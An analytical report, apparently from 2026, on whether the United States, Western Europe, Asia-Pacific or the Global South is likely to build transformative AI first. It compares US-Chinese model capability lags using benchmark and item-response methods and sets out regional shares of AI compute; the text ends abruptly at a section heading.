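# Where transformative AI is likely to be built first: the United States, Western Europe, Asia-Pacific and the Global South

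## What counts as building transformative AI first, and where

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. No AI system has had that effect yet, but a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build systems that could. Governments care which region builds it first, partly because a state that can give orders to the developer may be able to decide who uses the system and under what safeguards. Expert surveys usually cover when such AI will arrive, but *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) included region as one of 14 dimensions in its survey. The words "first" and "where" each have several reasonable meanings, and the answer can be a different country depending on which meanings are used.

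### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" to explain the priorities of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. The term means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Since that comparison leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. An AI system passes if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also passes if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. An AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, passes if it drives the transition itself.

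Most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI underestimated how large a change it requires, so Open Philanthropy later published a clarifying note. They had perhaps heard too much about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually describes something much smaller. The note charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) similarly argues that nuclear weapons transformed war and electricity transformed daily life, but neither changed the nature of civilization as the agricultural revolution did.

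In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) counted AI as transformative once it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that the field had not agreed on a threshold. Their threshold is easier to measure than Karnofsky's. It is also close to his condition about jobs and wages, so in practice the two definitions may cover similar systems.

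Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though its exact definition is also disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is itself not general.

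Companies and forecasters mostly talk about AGI, so it often stands in for transformative AI, but the two are not the same. Karnofsky meant transformative AI, the newer term, to be broader, so an AI that sped up a few important sciences could count even if it lacked many human abilities. The ten-part AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues measures human-level ability, not economic effect, so a system could reach 100% and still cost too much to change an economy. AGI has the practical advantage that people can test for it when a system appears, whereas transformative AI is defined by its consequences, which come later.

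### What building a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these parameters, which start out random. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, trillions of times. Developers then train the model further on tasks with checkable answers and on judgments of its work. To build a frontier model, they need specialized chips, data, researchers who know what to try, as much electricity as a small city uses, and the money to pay for all of it long before the model earns anything. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, as Revell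 reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

Running a model means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Both activities consume compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and researchers count it in FLOP: single floating-point operations, such as one multiplication. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), a common rule of thumb is

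training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, 100,000 chips would finish the training in about 35 days. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds on one chip. Sixty billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run.

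A model can be trained in one country and run in another. Training uses chips at one site, or at a few sites with very fast links between them, for weeks or months. Running the model requires chips for as long as it has users, and those chips can be almost anywhere. An AI would presumably have to run in enormous numbers of copies to transform an economy, so a region could train it first yet lack the chips to use it widely.

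### When a system counts as first

A developer might finish training a transformative system, release it months later, announce at another time that it has reached AGI, and wait years before economists detect its effect in growth statistics. Different companies in different regions could reach each of these milestones first.

Outsiders can check release dates, and most public comparisons between regions use them. They are a worse guide to who is ahead when developers hold models back. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed slowing the release of frontier models for safety reasons without fully pausing research, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. If American companies did this and Chinese companies did not, a ranking of released models would understate the American lead.

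Announcements are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra illustrates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, called the model meaningful progress but would not call it AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition.

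Brockman's wording also had few consequences. An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI, but when Brockman was asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). A region could come "first" in this sense because its companies are more willing to use the term.

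Economic growth would be the most convincing sign, but it would come far too late. Open Philanthropy observed that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed, though most of it had yet to happen. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, tend to raise productivity only after many complementary inventions. Growth might also appear first in a country that adopted the system quickly but had no part in building it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would have to apply it at a competitive cost before gaining any wealth or power.

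Building a system means training it, so "first" here means first to train a transformative system, and release dates are the best public evidence of that. But CNAS allows that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". If capability rises gradually over a long series of models, no single training run will mark the threshold, and it will make more sense to ask which region led during the years when models crossed it.

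### Where a system is built

A model's location could be the country where its developer is headquartered, where the chips' owner is based, where the data center is, or whose government has legal power over the developer. These are all the same for a company that trains in its home country on its own chips, but they often differ.

Google DeepMind grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014. A transformative system from DeepMind would count as British, and therefore Western European, if classified by the lab's headquarters. But Google owns the chips, and most of its largest data centers are in the United States. Classifying DeepMind by its headquarters has also become less certain. In August 2026 Google's American parent, Alphabet, made DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, the lab's chair and put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Alphabet's AI Leadership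 Overhaul* (2026). Kavukcuoglu had moved to California within the past year, and oversight of Gemini, Google's main family of models, moved too. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described the reshuffle as a shift of AI leadership out of London. The British government can regulate DeepMind's staff and offices in Britain, but it has no comparable power over Alphabet, which decides what DeepMind trains and on which machines.

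The meanings also point to different countries when a Chinese developer rents chips in Southeast Asia. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in the region's data centers to use Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* reported that they leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners and operators. The site might be in Malaysia and the chips might belong to a Malaysian or Singaporean firm, yet it would be odd to credit Malaysia with the model. Very little of the work has to stay there. Asia Times retold the story of four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with training data on hard drives and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. The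 trained model can be carried home just as easily, because a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one drive.

Suppose an American company trains its next model in Abu Dhabi, in a data center owned by an Emirati firm. The chips and the site are Emirati, but the developer answers to the US government. If the American company bought the chips itself, only the site would be Emirati. If it trained the model in Texas and used Abu Dhabi only to serve customers, the Gulf could not claim to have built the model, however large the data center. News reports about giant new data centers seldom make clear which of these arrangements applies.

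| Case | Developer's headquarters | Owner of the chips | Site of the data center | Government with legal power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Western Europe, with its leadership now in the United States | United States | Mostly United States | United States, with Britain holding power over the London offices |
| Chinese developer renting in Malaysia | China | Asia-Pacific outside China | Asia-Pacific outside China | China |
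| American developer training in Abu Dhabi, in an Emirati firm's data center | United States | Global South (Gulf) | Global South (Gulf) | United States |

From here on, "where" means the region whose government has legal power over the developer. If several governments qualify, the one with power over the parent company counts. That government can pass laws requiring the company to halt a training run, submit to outside tests or keep its model's parameters in the country, even if the chips are abroad. The other meanings are also less stable, because a developer can move its next training run by signing a new lease.

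This choice overstates the role of the United States, since researchers in London may do much of the work on a system that then counts as American. The location of researchers is a better measure of where the expertise is. Legal power also does not guarantee control, because a government may not know what its own developers have trained, or may prefer to leave them alone.

The strongest objection to the legal meaning is that a foreign government can have a strong hold on a developer without any direct authority over it. In November 2026 Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand to close the rental route, as CNA explained in *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). Within weeks Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to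 AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Beijing can give those companies orders, but Washington changed their plans by regulating their supplier. A host state also has leverage, since it could cut the power to a data center or seize the machines. Such leverage affects how quickly a developer can move but doesn't give the foreign government a say in what happens to a finished model, so the legal meaning still seems the best single choice.

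### The four regions

The United States is the simplest of the four regions to define. Western Europe here means the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. The label is loose because the EU extends east to Poland and the Baltic states, but its members share one AI law, so splitting them would make little sense.

Asia-Pacific covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, but China is always reported separately because a Japanese or South Korean lead would have quite different political consequences from a Chinese one, despite the countries' proximity. Japan, for example, belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies and is a close American ally. Taiwan counts separately from China under the working definition of "where", since its own government has legal power over its companies.

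The Global South covers Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East, and is the least coherent of the four regions. Many international bodies would put India in Asia-Pacific. This report puts it in the Global South because its government presents the country as a voice of that group and its income per head is far closer to that of Africa or Latin America than to Japan's. The Gulf states fit less well on income, since several are about as rich as Western Europe. They are included because of their location and their membership in the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Any figure for the Global South as a whole may therefore reflect Indian engineers or Gulf money and not conditions in Nigeria or Peru, so this report names India and the Gulf wherever they differ from the rest. Israel is included only because of its location. Canada and Russia fall outside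 all four regions.

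## How far each region's best models trail the leader

American companies have built every frontier AI model since 2023, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The best Chinese models have usually reached the same level about half a year later, and developers in other regions trail further behind. Analysts measure this gap as a capability lag, the number of months by which one region's best model trails another's. Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test used. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, they range from just over one month to about six.

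### Percentage gaps on leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. The simplest comparison is the percentage difference between the best American and Chinese scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

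These numbers are hard to interpret because a percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set. Suppose two models score 1,500 and 1,460 on an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which only the difference between scores matters. The leader is 2.7% ahead and would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing the predicted win rate. Point gaps can also mislead on tests marked from 0 to 100. A model that scores 96% is only three points behind one that scores 99%, but it fails four times as often.

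A percentage gap also contains no information about time. Six percent could be a month of progress or a year of it.

### Item response theory

Item response theory deals with the first of these problems. Psychologists developed it to compare students who answer exam questions of differing difficulty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version:

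probability that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. Software searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the models' results on all the tasks.

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) come to e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI restates capability in points, and every 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each give or take 28. The difference is 460 points, so the odds differ by a factor of

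3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time (12.5/13.5). GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time. The same difference in capability therefore produces a large gap in success rates on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks. Nearly all the problems in CAISI's three mathematics competitions were easy by this standard, with DeepSeek scoring 96% or 97% on each competition and GPT-5.5 scoring between 96% and 100%.

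The factor of 12.5 comes from a fitted curve, and no single benchmark shows it directly. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge were about five times DeepSeek's. That was the largest odds ratio in CAISI's results, apart from one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. Averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the ratio, so these results don't contradict the 12.5 figure, but it is probably best read as a rough guide.

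The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a related method. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark to receive a score. The scale fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Both methods reduce a model's abilities to one number. That works well if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but less well for a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

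### Turning scores into months

A lag can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which is less certain because it is a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's study of Kimi K3, notes that people usually mean the backward-looking lag.

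If both sides improve along straight lines, the arithmetic is simple:

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ leader's rate of improvement

forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ follower's rate of improvement

Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 24 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The leader reached the follower's current score four months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's current score. A backward-looking lag can therefore be short even while the lead is growing.

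Progress comes in jumps, because labs release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely have the same score. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. The first American model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so the lag is five months. If K2.6 is instead compared with GPT-5, which scored slightly lower at 150 and came out in August 2025, the lag is more than eight months. Analysts can report both figures as a range, or fit a trend line through each country's best models and compare the lines. Trend lines use more data but are slow to show a real change of pace.

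### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI has also found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. This gap approximates the Chinese lag because the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's 2026 data are Chinese.

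CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

There is little evidence that China gained two months between April and June. On the seven tests outside cybersecurity given to both models, the scores of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 never differed by much more than two percentage points. CAISI's July results also left out an abstract reasoning test that had counted for a fifth of the total in April and on which DeepSeek had done badly.

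Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model topped the ranking for building web pages on Arena, a model-ranking platform run by Anastasios Angelopoulos, who said it might be "the single biggest release of the year" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores that leans toward coding and office work. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 59, scored higher.

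scaling01 estimated K3's lag on two scales. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, a preliminary score of 155.5 placed it between two American models from early 2026, and the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines gave longer lags on both scales, at 2.9 and 6.1 months. One reason for the difference is advanced mathematics, which counts toward the ECI and where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

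The projected lags were longer still. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026 but not released to the public, would score about 161 on the ECI by scaling01's conversion. On the overall Chinese trend, a Chinese model would match that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On Moonshot's steeper trend, the match would come in late December 2026, after 8.6 months.

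| Measurement | Chinese model | Lag behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, ECI estimate | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
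| scaling01, ECI forecast | Future models, to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months, forward-looking |

The official assessment of K3 covers only its ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether models could build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American models 28.5. The evaluators called their results preliminary and based their overall cyber rating for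 K3 only on the browser test.

By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It scored 55 and came fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was about a month old, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Artificial Analysis had revised its index since July, when K3 scored 57. K3 scored only 44 on the new version, 11 points below K3.1 Pro.

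EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by December 4 the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the index. It also reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an earlier closed American model within 93 days on a different scale, the Progress Index. A comparison made in the week of a big Chinese release will nearly always look better for China than one made six weeks later, so a single ranking is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

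### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who picks the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance, found V4 eight months behind. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, well above CAISI's estimate. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found none on cybersecurity, chemistry or long documents.

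This can happen without cheating, because companies work hardest on the skills they plan to advertise and report the tests that measure them. K3.1 Pro fits the same pattern, though Moonshot also published some poor results. In Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on a test of long coding projects, 51.7 to 46.3, but lost on scientific computing, 38.1 to 63.3.

The gap tends to be wider on private tests. A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can practice on similar ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, DeepSeek V4 solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The contrast is nearly the same for GLM-5.2. But the two tests involve different kinds of work, so leaked questions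 may explain only part of the wider gap.

Private tests also don't always favor American models. Artificial Analysis keeps all the tasks in AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, private. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came second with a rating of 1543, just behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. That result is evidence against the idea that Chinese models only do well on tests they have seen. K3 seems to have been very good at office work and coding, but much weaker at mathematics and hacking. The weakness in hacking may not have lasted. On a separate cybersecurity test, Artificial Analysis measured scores of 58% for K3 and 95% for K3.1 Pro.

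American companies also hold back some of their models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, or a version of it, from February 24, 2026, but the public got the related Fable 5 only in June, three and a half months later. Adding Mythos Preview to the comparison leaves K3's backward-looking lag unchanged, because K3 was well below it, but lengthens the forward-looking lag, because there is a more capable model to match. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 suspects that they spend less time on safety testing before a release, which could add about a month to the true gap.

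#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can use the stronger model's answers as training examples, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. The US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", and Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced such campaigns to Chinese labs. Outsiders don't know how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

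The indirect evidence for distillation is only suggestive. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index have risen faster than American ones, even though American labs had more compute and better models to help with the work. Distillation would explain this, but so would other factors that scaling01 lists: following a path is easier than finding one, the index covers skills that are easy to train for, and the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese labs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block much hacking work in their public models, which leaves competitors little to copy.

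If distillation matters a lot, the lag could shrink to roughly the time it takes to query a new American model and train on its answers. Distillation probably couldn't eliminate the lag, because a lab can't copy a model it can't access, and American companies would lengthen the lag whenever they kept a model private. Chip shortages in China also lengthen it.

#### Evaluators with a stake in the result

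CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers American export controls on chips. Its staff may feel some pressure to find a large American lead, which would suggest that the controls work. They could also feel pressure to exaggerate the Chinese threat, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which contributes a good deal to the gap. But CAISI published its method and scores, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on a public science test.

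The best reason to trust CAISI's figures is that people outside the US government get similar ones. CAISI's figures of six and eight months are close to Epoch AI's average of seven. A CNAS report, which the Chinese website Huxiu republished in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), gave a range of three to 12 months. Chinese sources aren't neutral either, as the 3% gap in China Daily suited a government that wants its companies to look competitive.

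Four to eight months seems a fair estimate of China's backward-looking lag on broad tests of released models. The lag is shorter for coding and office work, where some Chinese models have matched or beaten American ones. Broad tests are the better guide to who will train a transformative system first, but a lead in coding could matter more than coding's share of the benchmarks suggests, because AI companies use coding models to build their next models.

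### Europe, South Korea, Japan, India and the Gulf

CAISI's charts cover only American and Chinese models, and evidence about the other regions is much thinner. Europe's best-known independent developer is the French company Mistral AI. Its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on the ECI, about level with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. That puts the backward-looking lag at six and a half months or more, which appears similar to China's. However, OpenAI's o3, available since April 2025, scored 12 points higher than Mistral's model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, available since January, scored 4 points higher. Mistral's score is also imprecise, with an interval from 124.9 to 136.5, and it is a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field.

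For a more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed every lab with a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index in mid-July 2026:

| Lab | Region | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 60 |
| OpenAI | United States | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 57 |
| SpaceXAI | United States | 54 |
| Z.ai | China | 51 |
| Meta | United States | 51 |

No developer in Europe, South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf made the list, so the best model from each of those places was at least 10 points behind the leader. The list doesn't show the exact gaps or which of those places was closest. Ten points is a smaller gap than it sounds, since Moonshot gained 13 on the same index between Kimi K2.6 in April and K3 in July. Google, widely considered a major developer, also missed the list, so a score below 50 doesn't prove that a lab is out of contention.

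How far Europe trails depends partly on which country Google DeepMind's models are assigned to. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data assigned them to both the United States and the United Kingdom, but the 2026 version lists only the United States. In the earlier data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 a month later. Anyone who counts DeepMind as British could say that Western Europe was level with the United States at the end of 2025. Here Gemini counts as American, which leaves Europe's best model well behind China's.

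## How much computing power each region has

The United States has a much wider lead in computing power than in models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 is located in the United States, about 10% in China and 18% everywhere else. China's share falls to about 5% when counting the chips that Chinese companies own, and rises to about 14% when counting the chips they can use.

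### H100-equivalents

AI companies use many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them all to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Peak speed is the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, or 16-bit operations if the chip can't handle 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and a Huawei Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

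The unit doesn't account for memory, which matters a lot for running models. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may be better than the H100 at running models because its memory is so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold.

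Peak speed also comes from the manufacturer's specifications, and real performance can be lower, which is a particular problem for estimates of Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted that, on paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute. However, outsiders have little evidence of how well Huawei's chips perform in large groups.

### Location, ownership and use

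Counting AI chips by location shows how much electricity a region's AI industry needs and which government has leverage over the machines as their host. Epoch AI estimates location from customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. In the first half of 2026, the United States took 78% of new compute, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

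Customs records aren't fully reliable. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Counting compute by owner shows which companies decide who gets to use the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI bases its figures on chipmakers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Chinese companies owned about 5%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the same data and is part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI.

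The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which would add three or four percentage points to China's share. Smuggling could therefore explain most of the gap between the 5% that Chinese companies own and the 10% located in China.

Owning chips is not the same as developing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, and Google's chips also serve its advertising business and its cloud customers. A count by use is the best of the three for judging who could train a transformative system, but it is also the hardest to make, because cloud companies rarely disclose what each customer rents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) made estimates for five American developers from their power disclosures, financial filings and data centers:

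| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If the world had 15 to 20 million at the time, that was 30% to 40% of the total.

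ChinaTalk added up every source of compute it could find for China and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips made in China contributed about 900,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 450,000. The remaining million or so, over a third of the total, were chips that Chinese companies could rent in other countries. A separate calculation, which worked backward from the compute needed to train and run China's models, gave nearly the same total. The estimate is 14% of the world total of 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%.

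Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because data takes time to travel long distances, but the delay between China and Malaysia matters little if all the chips doing the training are in Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training models in Southeast Asia by late 2025. The American restrictions of November 2026 are a more serious threat to this part of China's compute.

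### The largest site and the share spent on research

National totals include many chips that nobody could use for a frontier training run. Some are spread across hundreds of small sites, and others are being used to answer users' questions or choose advertisements.

Training needs closely linked chips, so the size of a country's largest site limits what the country can train. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It grew from about 80,000 H100-equivalents then to about 1.1 million by the summer of 2026. A country with a million H100-equivalents at one site could train a larger model in the same time than a country with two million spread over 40 poorly linked sites.

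The share of compute that goes to research can matter as much as the total. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. In 2024, research had the larger share, and most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A region with 2 million H100-equivalents that devotes 60% of them to frontier research would have 1.2 million for research, more than the 1 million in a region that has 10 million and devotes 10%.

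This could help China if Beijing directed its companies' chips toward a single project, but Chinese compute is currently divided among many rival companies. Their combined compute, including what they rent, is only about 1.6 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's user data cover no Chinese developers, so they don't show how much of China's compute goes to research.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

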